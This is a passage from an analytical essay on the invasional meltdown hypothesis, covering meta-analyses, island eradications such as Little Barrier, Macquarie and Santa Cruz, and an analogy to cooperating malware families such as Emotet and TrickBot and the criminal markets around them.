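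Support for meltdown was also 41 percentage points lower in the later half of the tests than in the earlier half. With about 15 tests in each half, the difference is roughly six tests, so it could easily have been smaller or larger. Jeschke and colleagues found the decline statistically significant only across all six hypotheses together. They suggest that such declines occur because journal editors find supportive results more interesting while an idea is new, and because researchers first look for an effect in the species where they expect it to be strong.

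Braga and colleagues screened 637 papers that cited Simberloff and Von Holle's 1999 article and kept the 150 that reported an interaction between at least two introduced species. (Ricciardi and Simberloff later gave the number of studies as 876, but that is the number of citations the 1999 article had received by May 2017.) Of the 150 studies, 95 supported the hypothesis, 35 cast doubt on it and 20 were inconclusive. Support did not clearly decline over time.

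Of the studies, 63% supported invasional meltdown, but a study counted as supporting if it found a positive effect among the introduced species. One supporting study showed that an introduced bird passes viable seeds of an introduced shrub. The researchers wanted to learn which birds spread the seeds, and most of the other studies weren't designed to test meltdown either. The 63% therefore mostly measures how often these papers reported some kind of help.

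Most of the 58 studies of one-way effects supported the meltdown hypothesis, as did most of the 58 studies of three or more species. The 34 studies of pairs in which each species affected the other were about equally split between supporting and questioning it. Most of the studies in this last group that measured survival, growth or reproduction found that the two species harmed each other.

Braga and colleagues also sorted the studies by what they measured, counting a study more than once if it measured several things. They recorded 89 entries for effects on individuals, such as growth or diet, and 87 for effects on populations. Only 21 concerned whole communities, and only 3 ecosystems. Almost none of the studies measured the rate of new invasions.

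### Averaging the effects

A meta-analysis converts the results of different experiments to a common scale and averages them, so a large effect counts for more than a small one. Jackson used a scale called Hedges' *d*. Suppose young crabs gain an average of 10 grams when they live alone and 8 grams with a second invader, and individual crabs typically differ from the average by 4 grams. Then *d* is (8 − 10)/4, or −0.5, before a small correction for sample size.

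Jackson could calculate *d* for 57 observations of one introduced animal's effect on another. The average was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.19 to −0.21, so the animals tended to do worse together. But the result came largely from controlled experiments, where the average was −0.97. In field studies it was −0.27, not statistically distinguishable from zero. Animals in a tank can't move away from each other, so the experiments may exaggerate how much they compete in the wild.

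Jackson also counted results from a wider set of 179 observations, of which 46% were neutral, 39% negative and 16% positive. Neutral results can be the most common even when the average is clearly negative, because many small experiments can't detect a moderate effect. If the second invader slows the crabs' growth by half a standard deviation, an experiment with ten crabs in each group will find a statistically significant difference less than one time in five. The other experiments will be counted as neutral, although an average of all of them would reveal the effect.

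Jackson's 45 comparisons of joint impacts on native species, drawn from 15 papers, were antagonistic on average (*d* = −0.80). Of these, 58% were additive, 38% antagonistic and 4% (two cases) synergistic. "Additive" means that the experiment couldn't distinguish the loss from the expected sum. Some of the antagonism probably comes from using that sum as the yardstick, for the reasons the pond example illustrates. Jackson's explanation is that both invaders often eat the same vulnerable species, so the second finds little left to destroy.

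Results for introduced plants were similar. Kuebbing and Nuñez (2015), in *Negative, neutral, and positive interactions among nonnative plants*, reviewed 201 observations from 65 studies, counting all the results and averaging those from competition experiments. Both methods showed mostly negative and neutral interactions. Positive interactions were uncommon but somewhat predictable. They were three times as frequent when the neighbouring plant added nitrogen to the soil, as the firetree does. Woody plants were twice as likely as grasses to have them, and four times as likely as herbs.

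A smaller review, *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time* (Ballari et al., 2016), found only eight studies that compared how native species fared with one introduced vertebrate and with two. On average, the natives did slightly worse with one than with two. Ballari et al. suggest that two invaders may hold each other back, which fits Jackson's findings. But 106 of the 128 comparisons involved two carnivores, where one would most expect such interference, and many came from the same few experiments.

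| Review | Interactions covered | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeschke and colleagues | Any invaders | 30 tests | 77% supported meltdown |
| Braga and colleagues | Any invaders | 150 studies | 63% supported, 23% questioned |
| Jackson | Animals with animals | 179 observations, 57 of them averaged | 16% positive, 39% negative; average negative |
| Kuebbing and Nuñez | Plants with plants | 201 observations | Mostly negative or neutral |
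| Ballari et al. | Pairs of vertebrates and their effect on natives | 128 comparisons | Natives did no better with one invader than with two |

### Why the reviews disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from whether reviewers count studies or average their effects. If, for example, six of ten studies find slight help (*d* = 0.2) and four find strong harm (*d* = −1.5), a reviewer who counts them will report that 60% support the hypothesis, while one who averages them will get −0.48 and report that invaders hinder one another. Both are right, but the count is a better guide to how often help occurs, and the average to whether help or harm is stronger overall.

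The reviewers also searched for studies differently. Braga and colleagues included only papers that cited the founding article on meltdown. Jackson also searched for words such as "compete" and "interact", which brought in many studies of competition that may not have been written with meltdown in mind. This difference alone could explain much of the gap.

The two reviews that found little help between invaders left out the kinds of pairs that showed the most help in the previous sections. Jackson covered only interactions between animals, and Kuebbing and Nuñez covered only interactions between plants. Both reviews therefore exclude the fig and its wasp, pines and their root fungi, the firetree and the white-eye, and celandine and the ant that plants its seeds. Two plants in the same pot usually compete because they need the same light, water and nutrients, whereas a plant and its pollinator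 need different things. Neither review shows how often introduced species of very different kinds help one another.

Publication bias affects both methods. Suppose half of 100 tests find that invaders help one another, and journals publish all of those but only half of the rest. A count of the published tests will then show 67% support. An average will also be too favourable, but a meta-analyst can look for signs of the problem. Small studies give more scattered results than large ones, and if the unwelcome results are missing, the scatter tends to be lopsided. Jackson found no such pattern, and calculated that it would take more than 1,100 missing studies with no effect to make the negative average statistically insignificant.

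However, tests of this kind can't detect a biased choice of species. If researchers put crabs together because they expect them to fight, the average will be negative even if it is calculated correctly. In 31 of Jackson's 57 averaged observations, the animal having the effect was an aquatic arthropod, usually one such as a crab, crayfish or amphipod. These animals often fight and eat one another. Across the wider set, introduced crustaceans like these were neutral towards each other in 24 of 50 observations and harmful in 25.

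Researchers' focus on a few species distorts the positive results too. In Jackson's review, 47% of the positive freshwater interactions were cases of zebra mussels helping other bottom-living animals. Braga and colleagues single out four supportive studies that weighed heavily in their analysis, two of them about Christmas Island. Nobody has sampled pairs of invaders at random from the world's ecosystems, so none of these percentages estimates how often invaders in general help one another.

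Competition among invaders may also matter less than it seems. Brandt and colleagues report that introduced plants often compete less strongly with one another than with native plants. Two invaders can therefore hinder each other somewhat and still both gain at the natives' expense.

### When help turns into competition

The same two species can help each other in one setting and compete in another, which even a perfect average would hide. Ecology's long-standing stress-gradient hypothesis predicts more help where conditions are harsh. For example, a plant may benefit from a neighbour that shades dry soil, but in good soil that neighbour only competes with it.

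One greenhouse experiment supports this. Oduor, Yu and Liu (2024) found in *Invasive plant species support each other's growth in low-nutrient conditions* that invasive plants helped one another in poor soil and competed in rich soil. According to the plant science site Botany One, native plants also helped the invaders in stressful conditions. Part of the help therefore did not depend on the helper being an introduced species.

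*Increasing and fluctuating resource availability enhances invasional meltdown* (2024) found the reverse in an experiment where the neighbour was Canadian horseweed, a widespread invader. When nutrients were plentiful or fluctuated, the horseweed helped other introduced plants more and suppressed native plants more. The two results could both be correct for the species involved, but they show that rich soil does not always make invaders hinder one another.

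The number of invading species and individuals also matters. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Invasive plant richness and abundance synergistically amplify co-invasion success*, planted 48 native seedlings in each of 176 containers. They left eight containers uninvaded and added 12, 24 or 48 invaders to each of the rest. The invaders belonged to one, two or three species of the daisy family, including Canadian horseweed. The invaders' share of plant growth rose with the number of invading species, and it rose more when there were more individual invaders. A single invading species had little effect on the native plants, but they grew much less when there were several invading species and many individuals.

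This is good evidence that three invasive species can do more harm than one, even when the total number of invading plants is the same. But Hu and colleagues took the expected impact of a mixture to be the average of the single-species impacts, whereas Jackson used the sum. Suppose 48 plants of one species reduce native growth by 30%, and 48 of another reduce it by 20%. Hu's method would predict a loss of about 25% from 24 plants of each. A loss of 35% would then be worse than expected, whereas by Jackson's method a loss of 35 snails in the pond was antagonistic. Averaging is reasonable when the total number of invaders stays fixed, but it means that "additive" has a different meaning in each study.

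Their evidence that the invaders helped one another has a similar complication. They compared each species' weight in a mixture with its share of the weight in a container where it was the only invader. Most species grew at least as well as this predicted. But a horseweed might grow better among other invaders because other horseweeds are tougher competitors. Showing that invaders help one another would require finding that 24 horseweeds grow larger with 24 plants of another invader than without them. The researchers also planted every invader themselves and replaced those that died in the first two weeks, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether one species helps another establish.

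Nunn, Butterworth and McGaughran (2026), in *Density Underpins Shifts From Competition to Facilitation in Co-Invading Blowflies*, studied the maggots of two blowfly species that have invaded New Zealand. They put either 10 or 50 maggots, in different mixtures of the two species, on 20 grams of minced beef. Maggots in a mass warm one another and pool their digestive juices, so the researchers expected the species to help each other when crowded and to compete when there were few of them.

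They found the opposite. In groups of 10 maggots, females of the larger species, *Calliphora stygia*, grew thoraxes about 7% longer when half of their companions belonged to the other species, *Lucilia sericata*. Neither the *Calliphora* males nor *Lucilia* benefited. In groups of 50, *Lucilia* were 3 to 5% smaller in every mixture than when raised only with their own species. Mixing the species did not significantly affect how many flies emerged.

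Because the total number of maggots stayed the same, the *Calliphora* females may have gained only from having fewer large maggots of their own species around. That explanation looks less likely than it did for the plants, because doubling the number of *Calliphora* from 10 to 20 made no significant difference to their size, so they don't seem to have been short of food at low density. But the apparent help affected only one sex of one species in a few containers. The competition at high density is better established, and it is a problem for the stress-gradient hypothesis because food was scarcest there.

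The effect of one invader on another can also change as the invasion proceeds. In *Facilitation and Competition among Invasive Plants*, Wundrow, Carrillo and colleagues (2012) studied a Texas bayou full of alligatorweed, which roots along the shore, and water hyacinth, which floats. Over eight weeks they repeatedly removed alligatorweed, hyacinth, both or neither from 16 stretches of shoreline. Alligatorweed made it harder for new patches of hyacinth to start but helped existing patches grow, and its net effect on hyacinth was positive. Hyacinth slowed the growth of alligatorweed, so the overall relation was +/−.

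A survey of 104 other points along the bayou found that places with more hyacinth also tended to have more alligatorweed. Without the experiment, this could have been mistaken for mutual help. Such patterns are easy to find because invaders often occur together. Brandt and colleagues examined three large vegetation surveys in New Zealand and the United States and found that most of the invaded plots contained more than one introduced species.

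Help may also fade over decades. Yin, Meiners and colleagues (2022), in *Positive interactions of native species melt invasional meltdown over long-term plant succession*, used more than 50 years of records from a developing plant community. Positive interactions occurred throughout, but were more common while species were first establishing than later. Interactions that involved native species were positive more often, and more strongly, than those between two introduced species. The study inferred these effects from which plants grew together, not from experiments, so some could reflect plants thriving in the same conditions. But the records cover a far longer period than any of the experiments, and they show little sign that introduced plants got most of their help from one another.

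### Interference and over-invasion

Ecologists call it invasional interference when one invader limits another's numbers or spread by competing with it. Brandt and colleagues give an example from Poland, where walnut trees and Canadian goldenrod have both invaded fields. Fields with both invaders had more native diversity than fields with only one, probably because the walnuts thinned out the goldenrod. The comparison was between existing fields, which may have differed in other ways, but it shows how a second invader could reduce the damage from the first.

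In over-invasion, a new invader arrives or increases and takes over from an earlier one as the dominant species. The firetree's increase in Hawaii's declining *Melinis* grassland fits this description. Ricciardi and Simberloff distinguish over-invasion from serial replacement, in which newcomers largely or wholly eliminate earlier invaders. If the earlier invader survives in smaller numbers, the place still gains a species. Under serial replacement, new invaders could keep arriving for a century without adding much to the number of species.

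Jackson takes the negative average as support for serial replacement, and suggests that places have many invaders because ships and other transport keep bringing them. The Great Lakes record supports the point about transport. But the average is weak evidence for replacement, because one invader can reduce another's growth considerably without driving it out.

### How far the evidence reaches

The pooled studies firmly support only the weakest of the four claims about meltdown, that one invader sometimes helps another. Even Jackson's review, the least favourable to the hypothesis, found help in about one observation in six. Help is less common than competition or no effect among animals and among plants, but it may be more common between species of very different kinds.

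Some invasive species do help each other, but the reviews don't suggest that this is typical. Meza-Lopez and Siemann (2015), in *Experimental test of the Invasional Meltdown Hypothesis*, looked for mutual help between an introduced snail and alligatorweed in artificial wetlands. The snail preferred to eat native plants, which left alligatorweed with a larger share of the vegetation, but the alligatorweed did not benefit the snail. Escobedo, Miranda-Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Positive feedback between invasive species in a sub-Antarctic ecosystem*, reported a case in which the invaders do benefit each other.

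None of the reviews scored whether a species could have invaded without its helper, so they can't be used to estimate how common secondary invasions are. The evidence for secondary invasions still comes from particular examples, such as the giant land snail on Christmas Island and the fig tree in Florida.

The pooled evidence doesn't establish the strict claim that invasions accelerate either, because most studies observed a pair of species only once. Braga and colleagues mention an introduced shrub with more introduced species growing under it than under native shrubs. Researchers would have to count again later to learn whether the shrub is letting in new species faster every year or reached its full effect long ago.

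## What happens to the other invaders when one is removed

Removing one invader is the most direct test of how it was affecting the others. When managers on Christmas Island poisoned the ants, the scale insects declined and the giant snails became much less likely to invade, so the ants had been helping both. But the pooled studies suggest that invaders hinder one another more often than they help, at least when both are animals or both are plants. If one invader holds down another, removing the first may let the second multiply, an effect ecologists call release.

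In *Viewing Invasive Species Removal in a Whole-Ecosystem Context* (2001), Zavaleta, Hobbs and Mooney accepted that eradications often help native species a great deal, but warned that removing one species in isolation can have unexpected effects. They expected these effects to become more likely as more invaders interact, and as invaders take over the roles of native species they have eliminated. They advised working out what eats what, and what role each species plays in the ecosystem, before removing anything.

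### Cats, rats and petrels

Little Barrier Island is a nature reserve of about 31 square kilometres off northern New Zealand. It once had two introduced predators, cats and Pacific rats. Conservation staff removed the cats between 1977 and 1980, partly to help Cook's petrel, a seabird that nests in burrows and lays one egg a year.

The petrels then raised fewer chicks. Matt Rayner of the University of Auckland and his colleagues compared breeding records going back to the early 1970s. The NZ Herald reported in 2007 that 32% of breeding burrows had produced a fledged chick when the island had both cats and rats, but only 9% did after the cats were gone. Rayner thought the cats had been keeping down the rats, which eat eggs and chicks.

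In 2004 helicopters spread 55 tonnes of rat poison over the island. *Costs and benefits for biodiversity following rat and cat eradication* (Griffiths, Bell and colleagues, 2019) reports that in the high forest, where about 90% of the petrels nest, breeding success rose from an average of 5% to about 60% in the next season. Imber, West and Cooper (2003) report in *Cook's petrel (Pterodroma cookii)* that Cook's petrels on Codfish, another New Zealand island, also bred better once the rats there had gone. So rats were almost certainly the problem on Little Barrier after 1980. Catches of skinks, which are small lizards, also seem to have fallen between the two removals, and rose 18-fold after the second.

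The idea that cats might protect birds was older than this result. In 1999 the ecologist Franck Courchamp and two colleagues published a model of an island with birds, rats and cats, which Fan, Kuang and Feng (2005), in *Cats protecting birds revisited*, later set out and revised. If *B*, *R* and *C* are the numbers of birds, rats and cats, the number of birds changes each year by

*rB*(1 − *B*/*K*) − *ηR* × *B*/(*S* + *B*) − *μC* × *B*/(*B* + *R*)

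The first term is the growth of the bird population, which slows as it approaches *K*, the number of birds the island can support. The second is the number of birds that rats eat. A rat would eat *η* birds a year if it ate nothing else, but it also has an amount *S* of other food, such as seeds. The third is the number of birds that cats eat, where *μ* is how many a cat would eat if there were no rats. Cats eat birds and rats in proportion to how many there are of each, so they also limit the number of rats.

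Removing the cats eliminates the third term, but it lets *R* grow, which increases the second. On a hypothetical island with 10,000 birds, 1,000 rats and 10 cats, where *S* = 90,000, *η* = 4 and *μ* = 100, the rats eat 400 birds a year and the cats about 909, for a total of about 1,309. If the rats double after the cats are removed, they eat 800 birds a year and the birds are better off, but if the rats increase fivefold, they eat 2,000 and the birds are worse off.

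Fan and colleagues thought the model had serious flaws. For example, when there are no birds, its cats eat the same number of rats no matter how few rats there are. They rebuilt the model to account for the time predators spend searching for prey, handling it and interfering with one another. Release still occurred, in a mild form that made the birds scarcer and a severe form that wiped them out.

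Neither model distinguishes between chicks and adults. This matters for seabirds because an adult can breed for decades, so its death harms the population more than the loss of a chick. Rats usually eat only eggs and chicks, while cats also kill adults. In *Intraguild predation and mesopredator release effect on long-lived prey*, Russell, Lecomte and colleagues (2009) added the birds' ages to the model. In their simulations, cats drove a petrel population extinct within 50 years, with or without rats, while rats alone only made it smaller. Removing the cats let the petrels recover even when the rats multiplied.

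Their figures help show how much the losses on Little Barrier mattered to the population. Suppose there are 1,000 adult petrels and 900 of them breed, making 450 pairs. At 32% success they raise 144 chicks a year, and at 9% they raise about 40. With the death rates that Russell and colleagues used, about 22% of fledglings survive to breed, so losing 104 chicks costs the population about 22 future adults. If the cats had been killing more than 22 of the 1,000 adults each year, removing them helped the petrels overall, even while the rats remained.

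This is a rough estimate, because the death rates come from other petrels, and Russell and colleagues point out that the Little Barrier study had no data on adult survival. But cats can easily kill that many. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that cats killed 1 to 28% of the adults at the island's black petrel colony between 1972 and 1976. Black petrels did better after the cats had gone, although the rats were still there. Their breeding success was 50% in 1977 and 72% in 1996. The drop in Cook's petrel chicks is strong evidence of release, but it doesn't show that the species would have been better off if the cats had stayed.

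Release also depends on what was limiting rat numbers. If it was food, removing cats will not add many rats. Rats usually breed fast enough to replace those that cats eat, and Russell and colleagues think that food limits their numbers on most islands.

### Rabbits on Macquarie Island

Removing a predator can also free a plant-eating animal from predation. Innovations Report's *While the cat's away* describes Australia's Macquarie Island, in the Southern Ocean, as a strip of tundra-like vegetation 34 kilometres long and 5 kilometres wide. People had introduced cats, rabbits, rats and mice there. In the early 1970s the cats were killing an estimated 60,000 burrowing seabirds a year.

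By 1978 there were about 130,000 rabbits, according to the University of Waikato, and they were destroying the vegetation. Late that year managers introduced the myxoma virus, which is deadly to rabbits. The virus worked where earlier poisoning trials had not, but it never established itself permanently, so managers had to keep releasing it. They had also begun controlling the cats in 1975, and by 2001 the cats were gone.

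Rabbit numbers then rose substantially, although the virus programme was still running. Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues (2009), in *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island*, combined rabbit counts, vegetation plot surveys and satellite images, and found rapid damage across the whole island. They blamed the damage on the removal of the cats, and expected further conservation work to cost more than A$24 million.

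In *Cats, Rabbits, Myxoma Virus and Vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues (2009) agreed that removing a single pest can backfire, but called the modelling "flawed" and saw little evidence that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. They suggested that the rabbits had increased because of some combination of climate, fewer cats, changes in vegetation and, above all, changes in the release of the virus. Bergstrom and colleagues responded with an analysis of virus releases from 1991 to 2006 and defended their view that the cats had mattered. Neither side disputed that the rabbits had done the damage.

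Both causes could easily have contributed. Suppose rabbits would increase by 30% a year if nothing killed them, and the virus cuts that growth by 20 percentage points and cats cut it by 10, so the population is stable. Without the cats, it grows by 10% a year and reaches 2.6 times its original size in a decade. If the virus also becomes half as effective, the population grows by 20% a year and reaches 6.2 times its original size in a decade. Asking which change caused the outbreak would then make little sense, because each made the other's effect larger.

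The argument is hard to settle because the evidence comes from only one island, where two controls on the rabbits weakened in the same period. Either way, managers who remove one control should be ready to strengthen another.

The authorities later tried to eradicate the remaining invasive mammals together. Helicopters spread poison bait in 2011, hunters with dogs tracked down the surviving rabbits, and in 2014 the authorities declared the island free of rabbits, rats and mice.

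An introduced plant can benefit in the same way when the animal that eats it disappears. On Palmyra, an atoll in the central Pacific, black rats ate the seeds of native trees and of introduced coconut palms. *An invasive appetite*, a study of house mice on another Pacific island, reports that both kinds of tree increased after the rats were eradicated. The palms make poor nesting habitat for seabirds. Controlling them has cost more than $2.2 million, and it would have been cheaper to do so before removing the rats.

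### Weeds that replace weeds

Clearing an introduced plant opens up ground and lets in light, and other introduced plants may be better able than native ones to use both. Ecologists have called the gap a "weed-shaped hole". O'Loughlin and Green give the example of lantana, a woody shrub whose removal let other introduced plants move in. In a 2016 review of such cases, the ecologist Dean Pearson and three colleagues called them "the bane of weed management".

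Some authors use "secondary invasion" for cases where one weed replaces another that has been cleared, which is confusing because the term also describes an invader's arrival opening the way for another. O'Loughlin and Green found 73 papers that used the term. Sixteen used it for weeds replacing weeds, and 14 for one invader opening the way for another. These counts indicate how much ecologists write about the problem, but not how often clearing a weed leads to it.

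Other invaders don't always increase when one is removed. On Little Barrier Island, four invasive plants showed no increase in seedlings after the cats and rats were gone, though staff were already controlling the plants.

When a second weed spreads after the first is removed, there are at least three possible explanations. The first weed may have been suppressing it. The removal may have helped it, because digging, burning or spraying disturbs the ground, and many weeds do well on disturbed ground whatever grew there before. The first weed may also have enriched the soil, as lodgepole pines did in New Zealand, and so provided nutrients to the second weed while shading it.

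A researcher could separate these effects by disturbing similar ground where the first weed had never grown and by growing the second weed in soil from both places. Without such comparisons, an increase after removal is better evidence of suppression for animals like the rats of Little Barrier than for weeds, because the predator left little behind that could have helped the rats.

A joint decline must be interpreted with similar care. The researchers on Christmas Island could compare baited forest with unbaited forest, but the evidence from Little Barrier is much weaker. Rangers there used to consider the European common wasp a serious nuisance, but nobody has reported social wasps since the rats were eradicated. The rats may have been helping the wasps, but these are casual observations, and the wasps may have disappeared for some other reason.

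### Pigs, eagles and foxes

Removing an invader can also do harm without releasing another one, if a predator depended on it for food. Santa Cruz Island, off southern California, has its own subspecies of the island fox, which is small enough for a golden eagle to carry off. Golden eagles, which are native to the mainland, colonised the island in the 1990s. They had plenty of feral piglets to eat there, and they also killed foxes. The pigs hardly competed with the foxes, but they nearly wiped them out by feeding the eagles.

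Both the pigs and the eagles had to be removed, and it was difficult to decide which should go first. Eagles were hard to catch, and shooting them was politically unpopular. But an earlier model had indicated that removing the pigs first could hasten the foxes' extinction, since hungry eagles might kill the remaining foxes. Trappers therefore concentrated on the eagles and took 44 off the island between 1999 and 2006. Hunters killed 5,036 pigs in about 15 months near the end of that period.

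One pair of eagles escaped the trappers and nested after the pigs had gone. *Does the Order of Invasive Species Removal Matter?* (Collins, Latta and Roemer, 2009) compares prey remains excavated from the pair's nests from before and after the pigs' removal. By weight, foxes rose from 17.5% to 51.5% of the pair's food, and native birds from 3.4% to 48.5%. In June 2006 the nest held the remains of 13 foxes.

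The island had about 264 foxes that year, so this one pair had taken the equivalent of roughly 5% of them. At least six pairs had nested there before the trapping. If all six had eaten foxes at the same rate, they would have taken 78, or about 30% of the population.

A single nest can't show what the other eagles would have done. Some of them had eaten no foxes when there were pigs, and might have switched to birds. Foxes had also become more common since 2001, when there were 137, which may partly explain why the pair caught more of them. But foxes were still scarce, and the loss of thousands of pigs was a much bigger change to the food supply. The result is consistent with a predator that eats whatever is available.

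Even this careful plan may have had a side effect. Between 2002 and 2006, conservationists released 61 bald eagles on Santa Cruz, where the species had once lived, and some hoped the birds would keep golden eagles away. Bald eagle feathers were later found beside dead foxes on neighbouring Santa Rosa Island.

### Choosing what to remove first

It is usually safest to remove all the linked invaders together, as on Macquarie Island in 2011. This works best when one method kills several species, as poison bait does with rabbits, rats and mice. But removing them together is expensive, and often there is no such method.

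If managers have to remove invaders one at a time, the right order depends on how the species affect one another. On Santa Cruz, the predator had to be removed before its prey. Where cats and rats live together, either order may harm birds. Removing the cats first may let the rats multiply, and removing the rats first may leave hungry cats that hunt birds instead. Fan and colleagues mention at least 80 islands that have both cats and rats. For long-lived seabirds, Russell and colleagues recommend removing the cats without delay, because the populations depend most on adult birds. That advice may not suit small land birds, which breed faster and live shorter lives, and whose populations depend more on their young.

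Managers on Christmas Island faced the same choice when they began a cat eradication programme in 2010, planning to remove the rats afterwards. *Modeling total predation to avoid perverse outcomes from cat control*, a study of the island's red-tailed tropicbirds, considered cats and rats together because the tropicbirds are affected by the total number of birds the two predators kill, and a fall in cat numbers is a poor measure of that total.

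When one invader has made it possible for another to invade, O'Loughlin and Green advise controlling the first. On Christmas Island, that means controlling the ants rather than the giant snails.

Managers can also cut off a resource that the invaders share, as scientists on Christmas Island tried to do with a wasp that attacks the ants' main scale insect. This suits invaders that depend on each other and have few alternatives, but it is dangerous when an invader can switch to eating a native animal. On Santa Cruz, dozens of eagles fed on the pigs, and removing the pigs first could have led the eagles to wipe out the island's foxes.

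### How often removals go wrong

*Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* reports that conservationists have completed more than 1,500 eradications of invasive mammals on over 960 islands. Well-documented backfires are few by comparison. In 2009, Dana Bergstrom described her team's study of Macquarie Island as one of only a handful to demonstrate such a chain of effects. Successes are easier to find. *Reduced vertebrate diversity independent of spatial scale following feral swine invasions* reports that Jones and colleagues counted 123 cases of native species recolonising places they had disappeared from.

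Nobody knows how often removing an invader has unexpected effects, because few teams keep monitoring an island once they have confirmed that the target species is gone. Researchers noticed the drop in petrel chicks on Little Barrier only because they had been checking burrows since before the cats were removed. On most islands, a similar drop could have gone unnoticed.

Only 19 of the 128 comparisons in Ballari et al.'s review of pairs of invasive vertebrates came from islands, and most involved fish, so the review doesn't provide the missing rate.

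The answer can be unclear even where researchers do look. *Effects of a native avian predator (weka; Gallirallus australis) and colony density* concerns a New Zealand seabird, the tītī, and the weka, a native flightless bird that eats its chicks. Removing ship rats may have allowed weka to become more common. Tītī breeding success on one island averaged 81% in 2003, before the rats were eradicated, and 62% in the recent study. But breeding success varies naturally with conditions at sea, so two years are too few to tell whether weka caused the drop.

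Removing one invader can do harm at first and still be a step toward a successful eradication. At least 12 native animal species became more abundant on Little Barrier after both the cats and the rats were gone. In 2013 researchers found the New Zealand storm petrel nesting there. Ornithologists had thought the bird extinct for more than a century until a sighting at sea in 2003.

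## How malware families help and fight one another

Criminals often run several harmful programs on the same computers, and police sometimes remove one of them. The remaining programs may then have lost a helper or a rival, as can happen to invasive species when another is removed from an island.

A malware family is a group of programs that share code or work in much the same way. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) defines a ransomware family in roughly these terms. Ransomware locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. A botnet is a network of infected computers that someone controls remotely, and a loader is a program that gets onto a computer and installs other programs. An initial access broker breaks into organisations' networks and sells access to them.

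Malware families are harder to count than species. Europol saw more than 120 ransomware brands in 2025, but criminals often drop one name and start again under another. Different brands can also share code, as when the DragonForce group built its ransomware from the leaked code of two older groups, Conti and LockBit. A growing number of brands is therefore even weaker evidence of a meltdown than a growing number of species.

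### Emotet, TrickBot and Ryuk

Emotet reached computers mainly through spam emails. Its operators rented it to other criminals who wanted to install their own malware, according to Vumetric's *European Authorities Disrupt Emotet* (2021). Sophos named seven password-stealing families and three kinds of ransomware that routinely followed an Emotet infection. In the best-known sequence, Emotet installed TrickBot, which stole passwords and let criminals move through the victim's network. The criminals then used TrickBot to install Ryuk, a type of ransomware.

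TrickBot gained computers from this, and Emotet's operators earned fees. The operators moved $10.5 million through a single virtual currency platform in two years and spent almost $500,000 on servers and other infrastructure. The fees may therefore have helped Emotet spread, though nobody has measured by how much.

In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of Emotet's infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). ThreatDown's *TrickBot helps Emotet come back from the dead* reports that infected computers also received an update that would delete Emotet on a set date.

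On 14 November 2021, cyber.wtf (2021) found TrickBot installing a new version of Emotet. Cisco Talos saw several TrickBot servers send infected computers commands to download it. By the next day Emotet was sending large amounts of spam again, according to Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

This is better evidence of mutual help than ecologists have for most pairs of invaders, because researchers saw the orders directly. But Emotet had spread without TrickBot before, and its operators could have started again with spam or paid someone else to spread it. TrickBot probably sped up the comeback, but that isn't enough to count as a secondary invasion in O'Loughlin and Green's strict sense.

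The help was also deliberate. Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* cites researchers at the security company AdvIntel, who thought Conti's operators had pushed for Emotet's return. Conti is usually regarded as Ryuk's successor, and Emotet had greatly helped its operators get into victims' networks.

### A market in infected computers

Other criminals besides Emotet's operators sold this kind of help. For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues (2011) infiltrated four services that sold installations. Customers supplied a program and paid the service to install it on a chosen number of computers. The services paid other criminals, called affiliates, to infect computers with the service's loader. Some affiliates may have been botnet owners renting out computers they already controlled.

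The researchers wrote programs that imitated the loaders and collected whatever the services were distributing, without infecting anyone. In six months they made just over a million downloads, which contained 9,153 different programs. Of the 20 most widespread malware families at the time, 12 were using these services. Paying for help was therefore common, but the downloads don't show whether any of the 12 depended on it. The families that the researchers did not find included Conficker, a worm that copied itself from computer to computer.

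Installations cost $100 to $180 per thousand computers in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. A botnet can therefore be rebuilt more easily than rats can return to an island after being wiped out there. If police completely cleaned up a botnet of 100,000 computers, its owner could buy as many again in the most sought-after countries for $10,000 to $18,000, or for less than $1,000 if it didn't matter where they were.

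Caballero and colleagues also ran one of the loaders on a closely monitored computer. In less than ten minutes, the loader and the programs it brought in had installed at least ten others, including loaders for a rival service. So newcomers that had been helped went on to help others, which ecologists have rarely been able to show. But this happened on a single computer, so we can't infer from it whether the number of malware families worldwide was growing.

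### Brokers and tolerant hosts

Access brokers sell a way into a whole organisation. Rapid7's *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026) examined 530 offers on five criminal forums in the second half of 2025. The average asking price was $113,275, up from $2,726 a year earlier.

Most of that increase comes from adding a new forum, DarkForums, to the sample. On RAMP, which had almost as many offers, the average was about $6,400. If every offer gave a price, the DarkForums average must have been roughly $260,000, and the asking prices on all five forums would add up to about $60 million. But The Record reports that the analysis company Chainalysis traced only about $14 million in payments to brokers in all of 2025. Chainalysis can't identify every broker's account, but it also seems likely that many of the expensive offers had no buyer.

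Other figures suggest that access is getting cheaper. The Record also cites the research company Darkweb IQ, which found that the average price fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026 and described an oversupply. Passwords for ordinary people's accounts cost even less. In *Malware Finances and Operations*, Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023) found that the median price on one criminal market was $5 for access to the accounts of a person whose device was infected.

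There is some evidence that brokers' sales lead to ransomware attacks. Chainalysis found that ransom payments tend to rise about 30 days after payments to brokers do, according to BeInCrypto. But brokers also buy from one another, and many ransomware groups get into networks without them.

Malware operators also need servers, and some hosting companies knowingly rent to them. Europol describes "bulletproof" hosts that ignore complaints and court requests, often behind several layers of subletting in different countries. These hosts are a bit like a habitat that many invaders share. Chainalysis expects the loss of one of these hosts to hurt ransomware groups, fraudsters and state-linked hackers at the same time, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

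Infected computers can become part of the infrastructure that criminals share. Lumma is a family of infostealers, programs that copy passwords and other private data. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that from 2024 Lumma's operators worked with the makers of GhostSocks, which lets criminals send their internet traffic through a victim's computer. Europol reports that household devices used this way often remain vulnerable after police disrupt the network, so another criminal can take them over.

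### When to let others in

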